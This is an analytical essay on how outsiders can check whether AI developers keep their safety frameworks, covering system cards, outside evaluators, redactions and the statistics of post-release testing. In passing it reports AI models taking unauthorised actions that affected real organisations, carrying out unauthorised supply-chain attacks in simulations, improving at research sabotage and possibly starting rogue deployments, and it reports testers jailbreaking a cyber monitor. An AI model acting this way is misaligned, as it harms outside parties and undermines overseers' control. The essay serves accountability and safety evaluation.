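The wording of the threshold is a bigger problem for Anthropic, because the threshold is met if the company observes "or expect[s]" the doubled pace. In the week before the release, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. The day after the release, it told them it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If Anthropic already held that expectation on November 9, its decision about the 5.2 model is hard to reconcile with its own definition.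 If it formed the expectation overnight, or judged only the effects of the model it was releasing, the two statements can both be sincere. The public record does not show which happened.

A mistake here would not automatically make the release a breach, because none of Anthropic's listed plans for models past this threshold is a condition for release. Those plans include security research, logging of all critical AI development and outside review. The decision still matters because the threshold is meant to match the policy's definition of a "highly capable" model, and such a model can trigger the delay rules if competitors' circumstances also fit. According to GovAI's analysis of version 3.0, a highly capable model also requires an independent review of the risk report if Anthropic has significantly redacted it.

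### Whether reporting has improved

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman reviewed how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported their tests and argued that the reports mostly did not support the companies' claims. The companies usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, implied that a model was safe. Stein-Perlman also thought that they had drawn out too little of their models' abilities and published too little for outsiders to judge how much they had missed. This is a narrower criticism than accusing the companies of breaking their safety frameworks, because a conclusion can be correct even if the published argument for it is poor.

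Two months later, researchers published STREAM, a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. It asks developers to explain why a test is relevant to a threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and a human or other baseline performed, and how they interpreted the results. An observer can grade a single test on each of these points, just as they would grade a developer on each of the framework's duties.

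The 2026 cards are mixed. xAI reported human scores beside the model's for all its biology and chemistry tests of Grok 4.20, whereas the Grok Code Fast 1 card had expert scores for only two. Anthropic has openly said that some judgements became harder to make. But xAI still didn't say what scores on its tests of dangerous abilities would count as crossing a threshold, and Mowshowitz found no such score for Anthropic's weapons exercise. These examples give readers more data than before, but the reasoning from data to conclusion is still the weakest part.

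Anthropic defends some of this vagueness in its policy, saying it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Tests do go out of date, and a precise number can be a poor choice. xAI, for example, set a limit on MASK results to manage the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, but that risk has little to do with whether the model will lie in an assigned role, which is what MASK tests. These problems explain why a company might not publish a pass mark in advance, but it could still write in the card, after the tests, what results would have changed its mind.

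A broader audit suggests that even measured results deserve caution. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Readers can therefore seldom compare a developer's score with a second measurement, and second measurements often disagree. The audit covers AI benchmarks in general, so it does not establish whether safety reporting has improved.

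### What a card cannot show

A system card covers only the tests that the developer chose to report. xAI stated that it had not run its political bias, persuasion and sycophancy tests on Grok Code Fast 1, so readers know about that gap. They would not know about a test that xAI ran and left out, or about earlier attempts at a test that the model eventually passed. By comparing a card with its predecessor, readers can find tests that the developer stopped reporting, but not tests that it never mentioned.

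Cards also present a single conclusion for the whole company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) goes further than most documents by including a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the report's misalignment assessment. But the review does not show whether the staff who ran the tests agreed with the managers who interpreted them. xAI's framework allows employees to report non-adherence anonymously but does not require the company to publish these reports.

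System cards usually omit the order of events too. In the Grok Code Fast 1 card, xAI wrote that it had evaluated the model "prior to release" but gave no dates for the tests or the decision. A company that decides what its results mean after seeing them can always find a reading that permits the launch. Outsiders could rule this out for MASK because xAI had dated and published its limit before the card. They cannot rule it out for CB-2, because the published results would look the same whether Anthropic settled in advance what feasibility score would worry it or decided that 3 out of 10 was low after seeing it.

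## Weighing what outside evaluators say

Outside evaluators can get access to some of what a system card leaves out, such as unreleased models, internal records and the people who made the decisions. Their findings can be the best public evidence about the steps of a framework that a developer carries out in private. But the developer decides what to show them and often has a say in what they publish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that developers usually grant this access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

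An observer can put the same questions to any evaluator's statement:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model did the evaluator test? | An early version, or one without safeguards, may behave differently from the released one |
| What could the evaluator see? | Access to a model alone reveals little about monitoring, training or internal decisions |
| How long did the work take? | A short test can find a weakness but is poor evidence that there are none |
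| Who paid? | An evaluator that needs the developer's money has a reason to be gentle |
| Who could edit or block publication? | Readers may see only what the developer allowed |
| What did the developer redact? | The missing material may be the main support for the conclusion, or the main objection to it |
| What did the evaluator judge? | The model, the developer's argument and the developer's adherence each need a separate verdict |

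### Findings relayed in the GPT-5.3-Codex card

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes work by four outside bodies: Irregular, an AI security company; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); and the UK AI Security Institute. According to OpenAI, Irregular and Apollo tested a "near-final, representative version". The card is less specific about the version the two government bodies received. It does not state whether OpenAI paid Irregular or Apollo, or whether any of the four bodies approved the card's summary of their findings.

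Some of these findings bear on the dispute over misalignment safeguards, in which OpenAI argued that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. Irregular's results give that argument some support, because the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. CAISI's results weigh against it, because CAISI observed the model making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours of analysis, which resembles the long series of actions in OpenAI's definition of autonomy.

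Apollo found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models and human experts. It noted that such gains might weaken safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability", and OpenAI's defence was partly such an argument. According to the card, Apollo's tasks were short, used a simple simulation and explicitly told the model to commit sabotage, so they did not test whether it could avoid detection in real conditions. These caveats are sensible, but it is unclear from the wording whether they are Apollo's or OpenAI's.

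The UK institute tested an automated monitor meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests and found a general way past it in about ten hours. OpenAI describes an earlier campaign in which testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor when it was used with older models, and found six complete methods of this kind. OpenAI wrote that more skilled groups had needed less time.

OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It gave three main reasons: new methods would be hard to find, it would still be monitoring anyone who found one, and it could quickly fix those that became public. The institute's result weakens the first reason but not the other two, because the institute attacked only one layer of the safeguards. The card does not report that any outside body endorsed OpenAI's conclusion. A news story could accurately say that the UK institute tested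 the safeguards, yet lead readers to believe the opposite of what the institute found.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unwelcome result. But a developer that reports an evaluator's findings chooses which ones to include and how to word them, and readers can check those choices only if the evaluator also publishes its own account.

Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted from its 2025 report on GPT-5, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said that none of the redacted material affected the conclusions, but conceded that OpenAI's system card was clearer about which version METR had tested. It is therefore worth reading both the evaluator's report and the developer's system card when both exist.

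### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed a series of Anthropic's risk reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic says it wrote the report as practice for requirements that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose.

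In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk was low. METR had seen the unredacted report, an internal critique by Anthropic staff, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide relevant abilities.

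In one of its answers, Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it responds. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone with only the system card would have had little chance of catching this.

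But METR depended heavily on what Anthropic told it. It managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing power used for its models had grown. The review came closest to addressing whether Anthropic followed its policy when METR asked about whistleblowing. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its policy related to sabotage risks. That is reassuring only if employees who knew of a problem would have reported it and Anthropic would have told METR about any reports.

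In March 2026, METR next reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) had access to five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It said its confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model, so METR's agreement does not show that the company had good enough grounds for the release.

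METR's third review, in May 2026, covered Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field.

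METR agreed with Anthropic about the model but found Anthropic's argument inadequate. Neither finding shows whether the company followed its policy.

In both March and May, METR published one review of the report as first received and another of a corrected version. It recommends reading the first review, which is good advice for anyone judging a developer's conduct, because a corrected report may no longer contain the mistakes the evaluator found.

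The fourth review, from October 2026, was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered the August 2026 report. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" because they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

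This kind of agreement is weak evidence that Anthropic's safeguards work, and it becomes less useful as models improve. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public report suggested.

The finding most directly relevant to adherence came in November, when METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the policy's threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold would not by itself breach the policy.

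### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to shut down.

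The report assessed companies instead of individual releases, so it covered models that had no system card. This helps outsiders check whether companies meet their duties on internal use, which is otherwise very hard to do.

METR wrote that, except where noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions", and those conclusions were about rogue deployments. If a company had removed a detail showing that it skipped a step in its framework, METR would not have had to mention the removal unless the step had a bearing on rogue deployments. METR also acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the report, and that deciding which redactions to flag was subjective.

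METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the report. Any company could leave the project before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not have announced its departure. Four companies stayed, and readers can't tell whether any others left.

### Who controls publication

The terms of METR's work have varied a good deal:

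| Publication | The developer's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed the text under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| METR, May 2026 | Each company could redact its own private information | METR noted only the redactions it thought highly relevant |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic could redact or veto the review | Anthropic did neither, and METR made minor changes after its feedback |
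| METR, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact private information, and METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The November entry refers to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. The October review had no redactions, but its reviewers had seen far less. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a developer's openness, because evaluators who see little confidential information have little to redact.

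Heavy redaction makes a conclusion harder to check. In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence in its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would help most. It did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

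If there was only one reviewer, a developer's power to veto the review does not change how much a clean review should lower the probability of a breach, because the developer would have no reason to block a clean review. Suppose a reviewer would find a breach in 60% of cases where there was one, and would wrongly report one in 5% of cases where there was none (these rates are invented). The likelihood ratio for a clean review is then 40/95, or about 0.42, which lowers a 20% probability of a breach to about 10%, with or without the veto.

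But suppose the developer quietly engaged three reviewers who worked independently of each other, and published one clean review if it received any. The chance of at least one clean review is 78% if there was a breach (1 − 0.6³) and almost 100% if there was not. The ratio rises to about 0.78, and the probability of a breach falls only to about 16%. An observer should ask how many reviewers a developer engaged as well as what the published reviews found. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that reviewers write more gently when they know the developer can block their work.

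### Why "tested by" is weak evidence of adherence

Developers often mention in their system cards that a well-known body tested the model. This is usually very weak evidence that a developer followed its framework, because one that skipped a required step is about as likely to invite the same testers as one that followed every rule (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

The outside tests also tend to cover something other than whether the developer followed its framework. None of the four bodies in the GPT-5.3-Codex card reported on whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had received the documents it was due, or whether OpenAI had misalignment safeguards in place before it used the model widely. To support a claim of adherence, an evaluator would have to state which duty it checked, which records it saw, and whether those records showed that the developer had met the duty in time.

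Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. Auditors depend more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out serious deception only at the highest. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at the first level and judged the top two not yet feasible. Even a favourable audit would therefore have left considerable room for a company to mislead its auditors.

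A named evaluator is better evidence of compliance when the framework requires outside review. Anthropic's policy requires it for some heavily redacted risk reports. If that requirement applied, a published review would be direct evidence that Anthropic had met it. The policy also lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not done so by August 2026.

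Evaluators may soon address adherence more directly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" for outside evaluators whose role would include verifying that the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team had begun receiving this access by October 15 and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that verification is yet the most useful task, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. This objection applies less to framework duties such as finishing a test before release, which an evaluator with access to the records could check.

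### When an evaluator is missing

Sometimes an outside evaluator has not assessed a model only because the model was outside the scope of the review, not because the developer had something to hide. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* does not cover Claude Mythos Preview because the risk report it reviewed dealt with Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The omission does not imply that Anthropic refused to let METR examine Mythos Preview, or that METR found the newer model safe.

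xAI's absence from METR's report on four companies is harder to interpret. METR may not have invited xAI, or xAI may have declined, or it may have joined and then left silently. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and if one of the original four companies is missing from it, that absence will be hard to interpret for the same reason.

A developer that ends an evaluator's access may be avoiding scrutiny, but it may also have hired someone else, disagreed about confidentiality or decided that the work took too much staff time. Or the evaluator may have withdrawn because it lacked staff or found the terms too restrictive. Losing access soon after an unfavourable finding would be more suspicious than losing it at the end of a contract, though an observer would still need to know who ended the arrangement and why. If the developer promised that evaluator a role in its framework,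 the evaluator's absence could itself be a breach, but most frameworks let the developer choose its evaluators.

### Whether evaluators can afford to be critical

METR concedes that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that this influenced its decisions in the Frontier Risk Report to let companies leave silently and to contest relatively few redactions. METR also writes that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". That rule is reasonable for a report on catastrophic risk, but it would also exclude minor, embarrassing breaches of a framework, so METR's silence about adherence is weak evidence that companies followed their frameworks.

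Gyges (2026) is much harsher in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and that the two organisations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would have to withdraw.

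An evaluator's dependence on the developer is a further concern. METR states that companies it has worked with, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have given it access to models and tokens (in effect, free use of those models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Under Anthropic's own standard, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR could survive without one company's free tokens, but it would need Anthropic's permission to assess Anthropic from the inside.

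The published record nevertheless contains findings that developers would not have wanted. METR called one Anthropic argument inadequate in May and another far from adequate in October. On August 4, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that this happened in nine of 43 runs. The model lacked the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the finding concerns the model's behaviour, not whether those safeguards worked. The institute also had to disclose that it had deliberately left internet access on, which suggests it was willing to publish facts that reflected badly on itself.

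These examples count against the view that evaluators only say what developers want to hear. They are weaker evidence against the worry that evaluators hold back on smaller matters, since outsiders cannot see what an evaluator left out. Gyges is right that METR cannot force Anthropic to do anything, but an evaluator can help uncover facts without that power. In August 2026, Anthropic was assembling transcripts to share with METR when it found a set that its own search for security incidents had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that those transcripts contained a fourth case of a Claude model gaining unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems.

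## Testing a released model against the developer's claims

Once a model is released, anyone with an account can test it against the developer's published claims, without relying on what the developer agrees to show. But these tests provide little evidence about what the developer did before the release.

### Claims about abilities and claims about safeguards

Developers make capability claims about what a model can do, for example that its hacking skill is below a threshold. They also make safeguard claims about what the released product will do for a user, for example that it refuses almost all requests for help with weapons. Developers usually measure dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed, as in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), but the public gets only the version with safeguards on.

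Outsiders can therefore disprove a developer's claim that a model can't do something by getting the public model to do it. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, it may be refusing, or they may not have tried hard enough. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Whether a harmful answer contradicts a developer's safeguard claim depends largely on the claim's exact wording. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered harmful requests at a rate of 0.00, based on thousands of queries in several languages. Any rate below 0.5% rounds to 0.00, which on 2,000 queries would allow nine harmful answers, so a single harmful answer posted online does not contradict the reported rate.

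OpenAI reports that in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (techniques for getting past safeguards), GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model therefore fails to refuse about one in twelve of these requests, so finding a working jailbreak does not contradict OpenAI's claim.

### Designing the test

The tester should first save a dated copy of the claim, because published figures can change. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five metrics changed after GPT-6 Astra's launch.

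The tester then fixes the model version and settings: the exact identifier, the date, the product, the reasoning effort, the tools, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). These details can change the result. xAI found that putting its refusal policy in Grok 4's system prompt greatly reduced harmful answers, so a tester who omits that prompt may be testing a setup that xAI made no claim about. Results can also differ between products. Grok 4 scored 71% on a virology test in xAI's web app and 60% through the interface for software developers.

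Other conditions, including the number of attempts and the grading method, should match the developer's as closely as possible. xAI had another AI model judge whether Grok 4 had refused. Outsiders who use human graders with a stricter standard may count more answers as harmful even if the model behaves identically. Grading the same answers both ways would show how much of the difference in results comes from the grader.

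The choice of test questions can affect the score even more. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of attacking known software flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the older ones may have been in the model's training data. Either way, the 100% score applies only to the original set of flaws, so measuring hacking ability in general requires testing on new ones.

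Finally, before running the test, the tester should write down what result would contradict the claim. Suppose a developer claims that its model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and the tester sends 40 such requests. If the claim is true, four or more harmful answers will occur less than 1% of the time, so four is a reasonable threshold. But a test this small would often miss a higher rate. If the true rate were 5%, the test would produce four or more harmful answers only about 14% of the time. Even zero harmful answers would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

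### Six harmful answers out of 40

Now imagine that outsiders run this test and get six harmful answers. At a rate of 2% they should have expected 0.8. The probability of six or more is:

Σ (k = 6 to 40) C(40, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(40−k) ≈ 0.00014

That is about 1 in 7,300, so luck is a poor explanation. The outsiders measured a rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 30%.

The calculation assumes that the outsiders drew their requests from the same mix as the developer, and they probably did not. Suppose 95% of the developer's requests were blunt and the model answered 1% of those, while 5% were indirect and it answered 21% of those. The overall rate is:

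0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%

If the outsiders used 10 blunt requests and 30 indirect ones, they should expect 10 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.21 = 6.4 harmful answers. Six is then an ordinary result, and both published figures are correct. The outsiders could still fairly criticize the developer's test for using mostly blunt requests, since people who want to do harm soon learn to be less blunt, but that wouldn't make the reported 2% false.

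Testers could help settle whether a released model matches the developer's claims by reporting results separately for each type of request and by running some of the developer's own requests, if the developer will share them.

The 40 requests also have to be reasonably independent, because six successes with slight variations of one request are closer to one discovery than to six. Testers, like developers, should report every test they ran, since leaving out tests with fewer successes makes the result look stronger than it is. Selective reporting could not plausibly explain six successes, though, because at a true rate of 2%, the chance that any of ten such tests would reach six is only about 0.14%.

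### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a leap in finding software flaws and in building exploits, the attacks that use those flaws. Some sceptics answered that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared the claim with the public evidence for each skill separately.

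To measure how well models build exploits, the research organisation combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The sceptics had partly been comparing the wrong version of Mythos Preview. Some of the published scores came from an early internal version that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the tests also could not separate the two models because both scored near the maximum, but newer, harder tests could.

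The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the rise may reflect how much people searched. In curl, heavily audited software that earlier AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview reported one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

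This review used existing results, and many of the scores came from the developers' own system cards and announcements. It is good evidence that Anthropic's claim about exploits fits the rest of the record, but it is only partly independent of the companies. Anthropic had also reported a high level of danger. If the sceptics had been right, it would have exaggerated its model's abilities, which is a different fault from releasing a dangerous model without the required safeguards.

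### One model with two scores

Epoch was also involved in a well-known dispute in 2025. OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that its reasoning model o3 solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch tested the released o3 the following April, it got about 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had inflated its score. But the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, the set of problems had changed, and OpenAI may have used more computing power. The gap was a good reason to ask OpenAI what it had run, but it could not show that the first score was false. (The scores themselves are ancient history: OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath's hardest tier.)

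ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, provides a cleaner example because the same organisation tested the same model with two set-ups. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

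ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference for the previous model. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. GPT-6 Astra's scores also depended on how much reasoning effort the testers selected:

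| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

OpenAI announced the 99.9% figure. Someone checking it at medium effort with the standard set-up would have got 38.6%, and could have accused the company of greatly exaggerating even though both numbers were accurate.

The right score depends on the claim. The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models from different companies because it treats them alike, but the higher score is more relevant to judging whether a model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI promises in its framework to test with the "best presently-available scaffolds" (the software around a model that helps it carry out a task), because a determined attacker would use them too. Outsiders could reasonably object if a developer reported only the result from a weaker set-up as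 evidence that a model was below a threshold.

### A result that supported OpenAI's rating

Outside tests can also support a developer's claims. OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in its framework. One way to reach this level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

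On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a test close to that definition. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no weak route deliberately planted for models to find.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, failed every time. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run.

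The model succeeded in all 12 tests, which implies a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, with 95% confidence. That rate may not hold for other networks, because the institute ran all 12 tests on this one.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's other limits. No security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended, though it did not give them any login details. The institute nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and said that they supported the Critical rating.

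Irregular's earlier evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, had instead found that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The institute's finding is compatible with this, since the targets differed and the institute's models had a head start. But a reader who had treated Irregular's failure to observe an ability as evidence that the model lacked it would have concluded too early that OpenAI's rating was exaggerated. OpenAI had been more careful, writing while GPT-6 Astra was still in development that it could not rule out the Critical level.

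The institute examined GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its launch, so this was not strictly a post-release test. It needed OpenAI's cooperation to test both models without their cyber safeguards. Because those safeguards were absent, the result is not evidence of how well they work.

The result is also limited evidence that OpenAI followed its framework. It supports OpenAI's decision that a duty applied, but a test of the model's hacking ability cannot show whether OpenAI met that duty. Under version 2 of the framework, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

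### What tests of safeguards have found

By December 2025, the UK institute had studied more than 30 advanced models. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that every model the institute tested was still vulnerable to jailbreaks. Finding another jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about any one developer. If testers can get past the safeguards of careful and careless companies alike, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. It is more informative to know how much effort the testers needed, what share of requests worked, and how serious the resulting help was. For example, the institute spent ten hours finding a way past OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex.

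A second test checked whether a model stays within its instructions. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as good at "respecting task boundaries". On September 28, 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software they rely on. The institute's finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description. But OpenAI made a broad claim without a number, and the institute measured one kind of misconduct, so the model could be worse in these scenarios and better behaved in general. Because OpenAI's claim is too vague to contradict easily, there is good reason to ask the company for the measurement behind it.

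### Replies to expect from the developer

Developers most often reply that outside testers used a different version of the model. This is often true, and the difference can matter a great deal. For example, the AI Security Institute received a newer copy of Claude Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks at the time. Testers can check the developer's reply if they recorded the model's identifier and the date of the test. If the developer's claim was based on a version it never released, the claim was of limited use to the public, and the developer should be able to explain how the two versions differ.

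A developer may also answer that it has since fixed the problem. OpenAI checks that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, so old methods may well stop working. The tester should repeat the original requests and add new ones of the same type. If the model now refuses only the originals, the fix was narrow. A successful fix helps users, but it doesn't change whether the claim was true when the developer made it.

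If the developer objects that the outsiders used a different set-up, it matters whether that set-up was weaker or stronger than the developer's. For GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a weaker set-up fully explained the lower score. But if a developer claims that a model cannot do something dangerous, and outsiders get it to do so with better tools, the objection amounts to admitting that the developer's own testing was too weak. The remaining questions are whether those tools were available to a real attacker and whether the developer could have been expected to try them.

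The fourth reply is that the model's answers were harmless. A model can comply with a request but produce something useless, wrong or available in any library. Testers can have qualified experts judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and mix in harmless examples as a check. Their judgments can change the conclusion. If experts decided that four of the six answers in the earlier example were harmless, two would remain, and a model with a true rate of 2% would produce two or more about 19% of the time. However, the comparison is fair only if the developer's original graders applied a similar standard.

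### When a contradiction bears on adherence

A developer can follow its framework and still reach a wrong conclusion. Proving that conclusion false therefore shows a breach only if the framework made the test result itself a condition, or if the developer skipped something the framework required in reaching the conclusion.

Even a numerical condition may not apply to an outside result. xAI's August 2025 framework limited harmful answers to 1 in 20 restricted questions, as measured by xAI's own internal test. Suppose outsiders tested the model against this limit and got harmful answers to six of 40 questions, or 15%. If the true rate were 5%, a result at least that high would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. The outsiders would have grounds to doubt xAI's result, but they would not have shown that xAI breached its framework.

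This changes if the framework requires the developer to look again when new evidence appears. OpenAI promises that if it finds "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It also promises to watch for better elicitation methods and reassess its evaluations "as needed". The promise about safeguards is firmer because it specifies a trigger and two required actions, but it has no deadline, and OpenAI does not promise to publish the review.

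Outsiders can help establish the trigger by sending the developer the full result, with enough detail to reproduce it, and keeping proof of the date. Otherwise, the company can truthfully reply that it never saw the evidence. They can then ask whether it confirmed the finding and reviewed its safeguards. If the company publicly dismisses a well-documented result without trying to reproduce it, that is real evidence that it breached this rule. A weakness that remains months later is less convincing evidence, since OpenAI may have reviewed its safeguards and decided that the other layers were enough.

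Google's framework requires reassessment when the model's own performance materially improves, a condition at issue in the dispute over Deep Think. An outside test could help show that this had happened. A new jailbreak for an unchanged model would not trigger that duty.

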